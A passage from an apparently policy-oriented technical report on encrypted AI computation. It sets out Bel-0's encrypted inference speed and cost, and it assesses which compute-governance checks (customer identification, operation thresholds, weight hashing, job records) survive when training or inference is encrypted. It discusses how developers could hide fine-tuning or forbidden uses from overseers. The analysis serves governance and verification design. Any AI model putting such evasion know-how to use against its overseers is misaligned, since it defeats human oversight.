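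Belfort says it made this choice because the evaluation keys are so large. The server needs about 45 gigabytes of them for each secret key, so a thousand users with separate keys would require 45 terabytes. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give each user or organisation a separate key in future releases. Even then, users will have to trust the program on their own device, which has access to the prompt before encryption and holds the key.

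Researchers have also extracted secrets from some FHE software by measuring the machine it ran on. Such attacks can work on the customer's device, but not on the operator's accelerators, because those never hold the unencrypted key.

### MPC does not always need a hard problem

MPC based on Shamir shares can avoid these mathematical assumptions if a majority of the operators are honest. Neither a quantum computer nor a better lattice algorithm would help a group with too few shares recover the data.

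The guarantee covers only what the operators hold. Their messages cross a network, usually under ordinary encryption. Someone who recorded all the traffic and later broke that encryption could collect enough shares to reconstruct the data.

Multi-party computation protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority need computational assumptions, for example to make Beaver triples without a trusted dealer or for oblivious transfer. Threshold FHE, like ordinary FHE, usually relies on Ring-LWE.

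### Why a secret attack would be a poor basis for oversight

A government that discovered a practical attack on FHE might be tempted to keep it secret and use it to read encrypted jobs. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed comparable discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. Unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or, as far as the statement indicates, FHE. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, withheld the methods, and are moving their systems to new cryptography by mid-2027.

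If someone found a secret attack on FHE, others would probably find it soon too. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Customers who suspected an attack could also switch to another scheme or to MPC, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to switch.

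The government would also have trouble using what it found. If it accused a company of breaking a rule, it would have to explain how it had read the prompts or ask a court to accept evidence of unknown origin. Under a treaty, the accused state could dismiss the decrypted text as a forgery, and other members could not check it without learning about the attack.

Keeping the attack secret would leave every lawful user of the scheme, such as a hospital that encrypts patient records, vulnerable to anyone else who found the flaw. The attack would work on every customer's records, whereas a court order for a key can be limited to one customer and one set of records. Customers would also have no way of knowing who had used the attack.

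## How much does encrypted computation cost?

Encrypted computation hinders an overseer only when someone can afford to use it. In late 2026, a company can run a small language model under fully homomorphic encryption at about two tokens per second. At the same efficiency, training one of the largest models would cost tens of trillions of dollars.

### What Bel-0 can do

The speed De Poorter announced for Bel-0 is rounded up from 1.7 tokens per second on the eight B200s, the figure in Belfort's own list of limitations. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds. A 100-token answer therefore takes about a minute. Faisal also reports a stated security level of 128 bits, which means an attack would take 2^128 operations.

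Encryption hardly changes the model's output. In a test covering 304,061 tokens, Bel-0's token differed from the unencrypted model's in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 times.

The system accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens. It handles one request at a time and retains nothing between requests. Belfort recommends it for jobs such as summarising records overnight, but a contract of several pages would exceed the prompt limit.

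Bel-0 processes a full-length prompt at about 27 tokens per second, 16 times faster than it generates output. The prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so the operator can pack them into the same ciphertexts and process them together. Output tokens are generated one at a time, which leaves many ciphertext slots empty.

In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured which operations take the most time when an encrypted language model generates text. In an earlier system, functions such as softmax took more than 70% of the time, far more than the large matrix products. A softmax over 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds in CKKS, mostly because of the division, which involves a single number but needs many rounds of approximation. In TFHE the division was fast but the 1,024 exponentials were slow, and the softmax took 57.9 seconds. Using CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the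 division reduced the time to 22.2 seconds.

### Was Bel-0 first?

Belfort calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data and the first to pass one token per second. It also says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Other results from the past year support some of these claims.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, January 2026) estimates that Llama-2-7B, running on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards with 128 encrypted tokens and 128-bit security, takes 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to produce each output token. The researchers timed one layer, at 2.659 seconds for the prompt and 1.025 seconds for an output token, and multiplied by the model's 32 layers. The estimates leave out the step that chooses the next token.

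In slides of the same title for the 2026 FHE.org conference, Park and colleagues reported much shorter times on eight RTX 5090s, the next generation of the same card. The first token took 15 seconds and each later one took 1 second. They do not say in the slides whether these times come from a complete run or, like the January figures, from a single layer.

The same slides compare this result with *Cerium* (2025), a framework that spreads encrypted computations over many GPUs (graphics chips, the usual hardware for AI). Cerium took 134 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight B200s, and 295 seconds on eight H100s, an older Nvidia chip. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focused on generating text and took less than 100 seconds per output token with the same model on a GPU.

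| System | Model | Hardware | Prompt | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200s | 134 s for 128 tokens | Not part of the result |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s for 128 encrypted tokens | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues, Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Not part of the result | Under 100 s |
| Park and colleagues, FHE.org slides | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 5090s | 15 s for 128 tokens | 1 s |
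| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200s | 4.8 s for up to 128 tokens | 0.6 s |

Bel-0 seems to be the first system to exceed one token per second, although the system in the conference slides had already reached that rate. The claim of a twentyfold lead depends on which prototype counts as the best. Belfort compares Bel-0 with Sylph, which generates 0.083 tokens per second. Bel-0 is only 1.7 times as fast as the system in the slides, and it uses much more expensive chips.

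The claim to be the first fully encrypted model holds only for models of this size. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (October 2026) presents AR-HE, which also generates text entirely on the server. The user sends one encrypted prompt and goes offline, and the server chooses each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. But AR-HE's tests used GPT-2 small, which has about one sixty-fifth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. Without any optimisation, each token took 4,668.5 seconds (about 78 minutes) on one H100. Bel-0 does more than Cerium and Cachemir, the two larger systems it outpaces, because neither of them feeds a chosen token back into the model.

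### Figures that cover only part of the work

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference* (Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou, April 2026) reported up to 80 tokens per second on one Intel i9, a processor for personal computers. Taken at face value, that figure is 47 times the speed of Bel-0 on eight B200s.

The speeds differ because they encrypted only selected layers of the model. The remaining layers run at normal speed on plaintext numbers. Which machine holds those numbers matters a great deal to an overseer. If it is the operator's, an inspector could read them and could probably work out much of the text. If it is the customer's, the operator does only part of the computation. We can therefore infer very little from the 80 tokens per second about how much hiding a whole conversation would slow the model.

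A system can also encrypt only some of the tokens. The January paper describes prompts of 4,096 tokens in which only the last 128 are encrypted. Processing a prompt takes 85 seconds, which is 48 tokens per second overall but only 1.5 encrypted tokens per second. The readable tokens also add a little encrypted computation, because every attention score that involves an encrypted token is encrypted.

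The conference slides show how this might be used. A user asks for tea shops in Taipei, and the assistant asks what kind, all in plaintext. The user encrypts only the last message, which says where they will be that afternoon. An inspector could read most of this conversation and would know its subject. Someone planning a crime could encrypt from the first word, but every token would then add the overhead of encrypted computation.

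Averages over many inputs can also mislead. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 7.04 seconds per input for BERT-Base, a small model that reads text but does not write it, on one RTX 5090. This is an average over 256 inputs processed together, so the whole batch takes about half an hour. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) reports 100.5 seconds for the same model on one 128-token input, using one GPU. Terrazzo is therefore better for processing 256 documents, but Tricycle returns a single result sooner.

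### What MPC costs

PUMA, an MPC system that Park and colleagues cite, reportedly takes five minutes to generate a single output token with LLaMa-7B. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) later found that a check built on SIGMA, another MPC method, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass through Llama-2-7B.

Neither comparison includes network traffic, but the model's structure allows a rough estimate. Multiplying by the weights causes traffic only if the weights are secret too. In that case, operators using Beaver triples publish masked versions of the weights and of every number multiplied by them. They publish the masked weights only once, because the weights stay the same. In Llama-2-7B, the other numbers come to 3 × 4,096 + 11,008 = 23,296 per layer for each token. At 8 bytes per number and 32 layers, each operator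 publishes about 6 megabytes per token.

The other functions need far more communication. Each layer applies a curved function called SiLU to 11,008 numbers. If each evaluation takes a kilobyte of messages, the 32 layers add about 350 megabytes per token. Bel-0 sends the user about 9 kilobytes for each token it writes.

A fast connection can carry 350 megabytes in a few seconds or less, but the delay caused by distance is harder to reduce. If each layer needs 100 sequential exchanges and a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the other operator, the 3,200 exchanges across 32 layers add 160 seconds to every token. The delay would be barely noticeable between operators in the same building and longest between operators in different countries, who would be the hardest for one court to reach.

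### Two ways to calculate the overhead

Faisal reports that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption. Bel-0 generates 1.7 tokens per second, so the unencrypted model generates about 120 per second for one user. The ratio depends on the hardware that runs the unencrypted model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in February 2026 that the start-up Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B on its own chips at 17,000 tokens per second, 10,000 times Bel-0's speed.

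A user who is waiting for an answer cares about the factor of 70. An operator cares about how much work the chips could have done for other customers in the same time. Commercial prices give an idea of this. According to Faisal, a dollar buys 5.6 million tokens from the unencrypted model. If renting a B200 costs $4 per hour, which is an assumption, eight of them cost $32 per hour. To match the commercial price, they would have to produce

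5.6 million × 32 = 179 million tokens per hour, or about 50,000 per second

and the overhead is

50,000 / 1.7 = about 29,000.

The second ratio is about 400 times larger because an unencrypted model wastes most of a chip's capacity when it serves one user. For every token, the chip fetches all the weights from memory, about 16 gigabytes, and does only a little arithmetic with them. If the chip serves hundreds of users at once, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. Bel-0 serves a single user, and that user's encrypted job occupies all eight chips.

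Belfort expects to recover part of this by having several users share one B200, which its benchmarks suggest could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar. Bel-0 now produces about 190 tokens per dollar at the assumed rent, so sharing would make it 15 times cheaper and reduce the overhead from a factor of 29,000 to 2,000. Faisal's article puts the extra cost at "more than 600 times", but the two prices it gives differ by a factor of 2,000.

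A 100-token answer from Bel-0 costs about 56 cents today and would cost 3.6 cents with sharing. An answer of that length from the unencrypted model costs about 0.002 cents. A bank might pay 3.6 cents to keep a question about a merger secret, but few companies would pay 2,000 times the normal price for all their AI use. A TEE is a much cheaper way to hide prompts from the operator. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that a TEE added less than 1% to the response time of a larger model on an H100. FHE will therefore mostly attract customers who do not trust the chip's maker.

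Belfort forecasts that by 2029 encrypted AI will be cheaper than running models in-house. In-house computation is an expensive baseline, because a company with its own chips often leaves them idle or uses them for one request at a time, so it pays far more per token than a busy cloud operator does. Belfort could therefore meet its forecast even if its service still cost hundreds of times more than ordinary cloud AI.

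### Memory

With the typical CKKS settings described earlier, a ciphertext takes up about 25 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers. That is 750 bytes per number when every slot is full. AI models usually store a number in 2 bytes, so encryption makes the data 375 times larger. If a ciphertext holds only one number, the factor is about 12 million.

The size of ciphertexts explains why Bel-0 accepts only short prompts. A language model stores the results of its attention calculations for all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to repeat them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token. For 513 tokens, that takes 67 megabytes in plaintext and 25 gigabytes in full-sized ciphertexts. The unencrypted model can handle about 131,000 tokens, for which an encrypted cache would take 6.4 terabytes, while eight B200 GPUs have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total. Engineers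 can store the cache in smaller ciphertexts that allow fewer multiplications, but Belfort still lists three changes it has to make before Bel-0 can accept longer texts.

Encrypted computation can increase the memory that a model's weights take up, even when the weights are left in plaintext. To multiply a ciphertext by a weight matrix, the operator converts the matrix into polynomials with very large coefficients, and many methods store several shifted copies of it. *Cerium* describes Llama3-8B under encryption as a terabyte-scale workload, although the original weights would fit on one GPU. GL, a recent scheme, can multiply encrypted matrices directly, which CKKS cannot. Shokri and Tsoutsos found that a straightforward implementation of GL would need terabytes of GPU memory even for small language models. Their system fits on a 32-gigabyte GPU because it splits the work into small pieces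 and keeps the weights at their original size.

Evaluation keys have to be generated and uploaded once for each new customer. Faisal reports that generating them takes about an hour. Uploading the 45 gigabytes of keys takes six minutes at a gigabit per second, or an hour at 100 megabits per second. After that, a request with a 100-token answer needs only about 1.4 megabytes of traffic.

### Faster chips

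The best-documented speedups so far come from ordinary GPUs. *EncryptedLLM* describes a GPU version of FHE that ran one pass of GPT-2 more than 200 times faster than a conventional processor. Newer GPUs are faster still. Cerium ran 2.2 times faster on eight B200s than on eight H100s, and Terrazzo ran 4.3 times faster on an RTX 5090 than on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020.

GPUs are still a poor match for CKKS. *Zephyr* (Seo and Min, 2026) points out that most CKKS software splits its large numbers into 64-bit pieces, while modern GPUs are built for 32-bit integers. Their software uses 30-bit pieces instead.

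Adding GPUs gives a less than proportional speedup. When Park and colleagues went from four GPUs to eight, a layer processed the prompt 1.7 times faster but produced an output token only 1.15 times faster. A single token requires too little work to keep eight GPUs busy, and transferring data between them takes time.

Several teams have designed chips specifically for FHE. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme that included Intel and the TREBUCHET project, and the start-up Niobium sells access to its own system. No one seems to have published a running time for a model of Llama's size on any of these chips. One public example for Niobium's service, *fhe-llm-demo*, uses a tiny model with a 65-word vocabulary that has memorised the answers to 20 questions. Its documentation presents it as a demonstration that encrypted inference works on the service, and the example gives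 no evidence of a speed-up for larger models.

Belfort has made similar promises. Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025) reported that the company had an accelerator on sale and planned a custom chip. Fourteen months later, Belfort released Bel-0, which runs on standard Nvidia GPUs, with dedicated hardware still to come.

Better software has brought larger speedups than any of these chips has shown. The time to generate an output token fell from 33 seconds in the January paper to 1 second in the conference slides. If both figures measure the same thing, the newer graphics cards can account for only a small part of that drop.

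### Training under encryption

Developers trained every model in the table above in plaintext and added encryption afterwards. Encrypted training has mostly involved much simpler models, such as the logistic regression on secret shares and the three-site statistical model described earlier. Abdennebi and colleagues studied only inference because they considered encrypted training impractical and too slow. Nobody seems to have reported training a language model with billions of parameters from scratch under FHE or MPC.

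Training is harder to encrypt because each batch of encrypted data produces an encrypted update, which leaves the weights encrypted too. After the first update, the operator has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts in every matrix product, whereas Bel-0 multiplies most of its ciphertexts by plaintext weights. Each update also builds on the previous one, so the weights need repeated bootstrapping throughout training.

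Bel-0's speed can still give a rough lower estimate of the cost. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^10 for Llama 3.1 8B. At 1.7 tokens per second, the eight chips perform 2.7 × 10^10 useful operations per second, which is 3.4 × 10^9 per chip. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 ordinary operations per second. If an unencrypted training run achieves 40% of that, the overhead is

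9 × 10^14 / 3.4 × 10^9 = about 265,000.

This is larger than the 29,000 for inference because training uses more of a chip's arithmetic capacity than generating text does, and because commercial prices also cover idle time and profit. The table applies the different overheads to a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. It assumes 100,000 B200s at $4 per hour each and no loss of efficiency from spreading the work across them.

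| Overhead | Where it comes from | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No encryption | 13 days | $120 million |
| 70 | Bel-0 against one unencrypted conversation | 2.5 years | $8.6 billion |
| 2,000 | Belfort's estimate for shared chips | 70 years | $250 billion |
| 29,000 | Bel-0 against commercial prices | 1,000 years | $3.6 trillion |
| 265,000 | Bel-0 against unencrypted training | 9,300 years | $33 trillion |

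The last row is the appropriate one for training. Using the factor of 70 would understate the overhead by a factor of several thousand and wrongly suggest that a rich government could train a frontier model under FHE today.

MPC might need less computation, but it would require an enormous amount of traffic. The estimate of 350 megabytes per token for Llama-2-7B is about one byte for every 40 operations. A frontier model with layers four times as wide does four times as much arithmetic per byte, so a run of 10^26 operations would still need about 6 × 10^23 bytes. A 10-terabit-per-second link between two sites would take about 16,000 years to transmit that much data. If the operators put all their chips in one building and gave each chip its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection, 100,000 chips could exchange the data in about four years. But sharing a building would remove much of the benefit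 of having separate operators, because one inspector could visit them all.

Small training jobs cost far less. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new data, may need only a million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 5 × 10^16 operations, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. At Bel-0's rate, eight B200s would need 20 days and cost about $16,000. Even if encrypting the weights made the job ten times slower, many companies could afford it. A developer could also leave the original weights in plaintext and train only a small encrypted add-on, which would avoid most of the slow multiplications of one encrypted value by another. An overseer can therefore rely on cost to prevent hidden frontier training much more than hidden fine-tuning of a small model, although developers would still need software that can fine-tune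 reliably under encryption.

### How far costs would have to fall

Suppose a government were willing to pay ten times the normal price to hide a training run of 10^26 operations. It would spend $1.2 billion, and the run would take about four months on 100,000 chips. For that budget to be enough, the overhead of encrypted computation would have to fall by a factor of 26,500, from 265,000 to 10.

Some of this may come soon. If Belfort's estimate for shared chips also held for training, it would provide a factor of 15. Another software speedup as large as the one from 33 seconds to 1 second would leave a factor of about 55. Dedicated chips would then have to do about 55 times as much encrypted work per dollar as a B200. They would also have to make up for the extra cost of encrypted weights, which none of these figures include.

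Memory would have to improve as well. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes in plaintext and 750 terabytes in full-sized ciphertexts. Training usually requires storing at least two more numbers per parameter, bringing the total to more than 2 petabytes. A cluster of 100,000 B200s has enough memory for this, but its chips would have to constantly move the ciphertexts around, and FHE programs already spend much of their running time waiting for data.

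The overhead would take almost 15 years to fall to a factor of 10 if it halved every year, or between four and five years if it fell tenfold every year. Faster general-purpose chips would not reduce the overhead much, because they also make unencrypted training cheaper, and developers tend to spend the savings on larger runs.

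## What happens to checks on training runs and rented computing power?

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to check how companies use AI chips. Some checks need only facts from outside the computation, such as who rents the chips, how many there are and how much electricity they draw, and these still work when the computation is encrypted. Most checks that depend on reading the model or its training data, or on recognising a type of job from its power use and network traffic, stop working. A few proposals still work in part, because an inspector could repeat an encrypted job step by step but would not know what it was about.

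### Who rents the chips

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify the identity of every customer who rents enough hardware to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The companies already collect names, card details, tax numbers and internet addresses, but customers can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues therefore borrow from banks, which may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer and trace its ultimate owner. Few customers rent on this scale, so a cloud company could examine each one closely.

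A new US rule also depends on who the customer is. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting chips in third countries.

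Encryption would remove some supporting evidence, although it doesn't hide the customer's identity or the amount of hardware. Suppose a Chinese AI company asks a reseller in another country to rent 5,000 B200s on its behalf. Without encryption, an investigator with a court order could examine the code and data on the machines, which would probably reveal whose they were. With FHE, the data would be ciphertext that neither the investigator nor the reseller could decrypt.

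The AI company would gain almost nothing from this today. Bel-0's speed suggests that encryption multiplies the computing time for training by an estimated 265,000. At that rate, 5,000 chips running encrypted training would together do about 2% of the useful work of one B200 training without encryption. The BIS announcement does not mention encrypted computation, but the omission hardly matters for training while the overhead is this high.

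### Raw operations and useful operations

Heim and colleagues explain that a cloud company can estimate the size of a job by multiplying the chips' top speed by the rental time and an assumed level of use, or by reading counters on the chips. Because some of the operations may be unrelated to the job, both methods give an upper limit, which encryption makes much looser.

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a small model on encrypted patient records, using 100,000 B200s for 13 days. The bill is about $120 million, and the cloud company's estimate from rental hours comes to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US order. At an overhead of 265,000, the number of useful operations is

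10²⁶ / 265,000 = 3.8 × 10²⁰

A table in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That is about 800 times as many as the hospitals' model. On unencrypted data, a single B200 could train the hospitals' model in five days for less than $500.

Legislators chose thresholds of this kind because more training computation generally produces a more capable model. A regulator who treated the hospitals' run as frontier training would be badly mistaken, but would err on the side of caution. No known form of FHE needs fewer machine operations than the same job on plaintext, so a run that exceeds the threshold in useful operations also exceeds it in raw operations.

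The regulator could correct for encryption by dividing the measured number of operations by the overhead, but customers would then have a reason to exaggerate the overhead, which depends on the scheme, the software and the chips. If it were really 1,000 and a customer claimed 265,000, a frontier run of 10²⁶ useful operations would appear to have only 3.8 × 10²³, slightly more than were used to train GPT-3. If the customer hasn't hidden the program too, an inspector can read it and count the useful operations directly.

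The wording of a threshold also matters, because the European one counts floating-point operations and FHE performs almost none. An estimate from rental hours would put the hospitals' run at ten times the European threshold, but a counter that recorded only floating-point operations would show almost none.

A developer might also try to stay below a threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals splitting a large bank transfer into small ones. They expect it to be hard if the threshold is just above the size of current models, because the next generation usually takes about ten times as much computation and would need more than ten cloud companies. MPC also spreads a job across operators, but it does not reduce the number of operations each one performs in the same way. With additive shares, every operator runs the whole model on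 its own shares, so each performs at least as many operations as the plaintext job requires.

### Telling training from inference

Large training runs are recognisable because they occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, exchange data between them in regular ways and send little to the internet. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect data on such activity to improve their services. Under the proposal, a customer would declare the purpose of a large job, the cloud company would check the declaration with an automatic classifier, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. One classifier cited in the proposal was 95% accurate at telling ten AI model designs apart, but a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

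Encryption makes several of these signs less reliable. AI jobs typically use low-precision numbers, which helps distinguish them from scientific simulations. FHE uses large whole numbers, so a classifier might label an encrypted training run as unrelated to AI before checking whether it was training. A varying load usually indicates inference, but an encrypted chatbot can keep eight chips fully occupied with one user, so its load may look more like that of training.

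Until researchers test classifiers on encrypted jobs, a cloud company cannot reliably distinguish encrypted training from encrypted inference by outside signals alone. It could still do so by reading the program, if its contract or the law allowed that.

Heim and colleagues consider customers who disguise their jobs with unusual number formats, altered network traffic or deliberately inefficient algorithms. They suggest that the lost efficiency could make many disguises too expensive for frontier training. FHE fits this description well, but they do not mention it there or in their analysis of what cloud companies can measure. They do recommend TEEs, partly to reassure foreign customers that governments could not force a cloud company to hand over their data.

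### Saved weights and training transcripts

Shavit proposes a way for an inspector to find out what a developer trained without seeing the model. Software built into each chip would copy the weights from the chip's memory, freezing the chip at random moments to do so, about once every ten days in the paper's example. It would record a hash of the copy, a short string that in practice matches only those exact weights. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved during training.

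Inspectors would later pick chips at random. For each hash they found, the developer would have to supply the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. A computer cluster trusted by both sides would repeat a few stretches of the training and check that it arrived at nearly the same weights. An exact match would not be required, because small hardware differences make two runs drift apart.

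If the developer encrypted the whole run, the chips would record hashes of ciphertexts. The trusted cluster could still repeat the steps, and its results could match exactly, because CKKS computes with whole numbers and avoids the rounding differences of ordinary training. Inspectors could confirm that a particular program had turned certain ciphertexts into others, and could work out the model's size and the number of training steps from the program.

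Shavit wants the scheme to support rules about training data, such as whether a dataset contains code for exploiting security flaws, and about the finished model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A verifier could not check either under encryption, because both checks need plaintext. The scheme treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which is reasonable when the owner of the chips is also the developer. But a cloud operator that never had the key cannot comply, so the duty to cooperate would have to fall on the customer.

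Encryption would, however, make a large run much easier to find, because the run would need far more chip time. Without encryption, a run the size of GPT-3 would take about 3,640 days on one H100. If there were 10 million chips in total, inspectors would need to check 2.43 million chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching that run within 30 days of its end. If encryption multiplied the chip time by 265,000, the run would occupy more than a quarter of all the chips for a year, and inspectors would need to check fewer than ten.

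Shavit discusses cryptographic training only as a possible tool for inspectors, and rejects it because such methods "suffer large efficiency penalties and cannot yet be scaled to cutting-edge model training". The paper does not discuss developers using these methods to hide a training run.

### A record of every job

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) argues that checking total training operations, or the split between training and inference, is "not sufficient against covert AI development or deployment". The paper is about a treaty between rival states that could restrict which models they run and what they use them for.

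In this design, AI chips sit in closed groups of perhaps a few hundred, and a tap on each group's outside connection hashes all the traffic. The overseer receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. The overseer can later ask to check a random sample, and the operator then feeds the originals into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. The set includes separate machines trusted by each side and by a third party. These machines rerun the job, compare results, and check whether the model was on an approved list and whether its use was permitted.

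The operator fails a challenge if an original is missing or does not match its hash. An investigation follows if a repeated job gives a different result or if the computers disagree. A job like the one on the eight rented accelerators could pass all of these checks, because the original data were ciphertexts, the operator still has them, and repeating the calculation gives the same encrypted answer. If the weights are in plaintext, the computers can also confirm that the model is an approved one, but they cannot determine whether it summarised a contract or planned an attack.

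Cankaya describes "covertly running whitelisted models for blacklisted uses" as the hardest violation to catch, and it is also the violation that encryption hides best. Cankaya's discussion of threats does not mention homomorphic encryption.

Checking a larger sample would not help. If a share p of all jobs breaks the rules and the overseer checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

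P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. But the formula assumes that the overseer recognises every violation in the jobs it checks. If it recognises only a fraction r of them, p becomes p × r. For a forbidden use hidden in encrypted prompts, r is zero, so the overseer has no chance of catching it, however many jobs it checks.

Repeating encrypted jobs is also expensive. At Bel-0's speed and a rent of $4 per chip-hour, repeating 3,000 answers of 100 tokens would cost about $1,700, compared with about six cents for the unencrypted model.

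### What one state can see of another

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which AI agreements states could verify. Satellite images can show a data centre's approximate size, and other sources may reveal its hardware. But "knowing a data center's scale and hardware only tells you so much", because the same chips can run very different programs. Encryption does not change what satellite images show, and an encrypted job uses more chips and electricity than a plaintext one, so caps on chips or electricity would still work.

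Detailed rules on AI development would need much more. Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort could make them verifiable, using special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified centre for running confidential checks. They present cryptography mainly as an aid to verification. For example, a state could publish a hash of a model or dataset now and reveal the original later to prove that it had not changed.

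Such hashes could also be used to recognise a known model. But encrypting the model's weights produces a different hash each time, and never one that matches the hash of the plaintext model. If a state published the hash of an encrypted dataset, revealing the ciphertext later would prove only that the ciphertext had not changed.

The study's idea of accounting for a country's computing power holds up better. The supply is limited, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less remains for forbidden projects. If they can account for everything except 20,000 B200s that run encrypted jobs all year, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²¹ useful operations at Bel-0's efficiency, less than a hundredth of the number used to train GPT-3. Under a treaty about frontier models, inspectors could tolerate that much uncertainty.

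Inspectors would first have to confirm that the chips were running FHE, because the same 20,000 chips could perform more than 5 × 10²⁶ ordinary training operations in a year, enough for a frontier model. A TEE would hide such a run from the operator with little loss of speed, so inspectors would have to check which technique a declaration meant by "encrypted".

### Which checks survive

The table assumes that the customer encrypts the data and any weights it wants to hide, and refuses to give the overseer the key.

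| Rule or proposal | Signal | With encryption | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification (Heim and colleagues) | Identity, ownership, payments | Survives | The customer still needs an account and has to pay |
| US rule on remote access (Morrison Foerster) | Customer's headquarters, amount of computing | Survives, with less supporting evidence | Data on the machines no longer reveal who is behind a reseller |
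| Limits on chips or energy | Chip records, inspections, meters | Survives | Encrypted jobs need more of both |
| Threshold on operations | Rental hours, chip counters | Survives as an upper limit | Raw operations far exceed useful ones |
| Training or inference (Heim and colleagues) | Power, network traffic, number formats | Fails until someone tests new classifiers | Existing classifiers learned from unencrypted jobs |
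| Saved weights and transcripts (Shavit) | Hashes of weights, repeated training | Partly survives | Inspectors can repeat the steps but not read the data or test the model |
| Record of every job (Cankaya) | Hashes of traffic, repeated jobs | Partly survives | The job matches its record, but its use stays hidden |
| Model fingerprints (Harack and colleagues) | Hash of the model | Fails if the weights are encrypted | Each encryption gives a different hash |
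| Rules on training data | The dataset | Fails | Someone has to read the data |

The checks that still work are mostly those Cankaya considers too coarse for a treaty. They can limit how much computing a company or country does but cannot distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one of the same size. All the failures in the table disappear if the key holder decrypts the data for the overseer, so these rules would have to bind the key holder as well as the chip owner.

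### Is encrypted training an urgent problem?

Neither Shavit nor Cankaya discusses encrypted training as a way to escape oversight, but the assumptions behind these proposals point to two different answers.

An overseer who worries mainly about frontier models has little reason to rush to counter cryptographic training. Shavit rejected it as a tool for inspectors because it is too inefficient, and the same inefficiency makes it useless for hiding a large run. A developer's demand for chips and electricity would reveal such a run long before the developer could afford it.

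The case for acting now starts with smaller jobs. Shavit accepts that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm, but the scheme doesn't cover fine-tuning. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that small data centres will matter and that better algorithms may soon get much more capability from the same computing power. Encrypted fine-tuning of a small language model may already be affordable, and the $16,000 job described earlier would take only about 10²² raw operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss that job, even with every wasted operation counted.

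Yet a developer who wanted to hide this job would hardly need FHE. One B200 working on unencrypted data could do the same fine-tuning in about a minute, for six cents. Anyone who owned a suitable chip could run the job without a cloud company seeing anything, and Shavit considers monitoring people's personal computers to prevent this unacceptable. Encryption would help such a developer only if overseers already watched nearly every chip capable of the job, which no government does today.

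A better argument for acting early is that a verification system takes time to build. Harack and colleagues expect at least a year of work, and perhaps several, before full-scale checks could start. If the overhead fell tenfold every year, encrypted frontier training could become affordable soon after those checks began. States that install monitoring hardware now would therefore benefit from deciding in advance how it should treat ciphertext.

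Encrypted inference is a more immediate problem. Bel-0 already works at a speed some customers could accept, and many of them have lawful reasons to keep their prompts from the operator.

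## What happens to misuse monitoring when prompts are encrypted?

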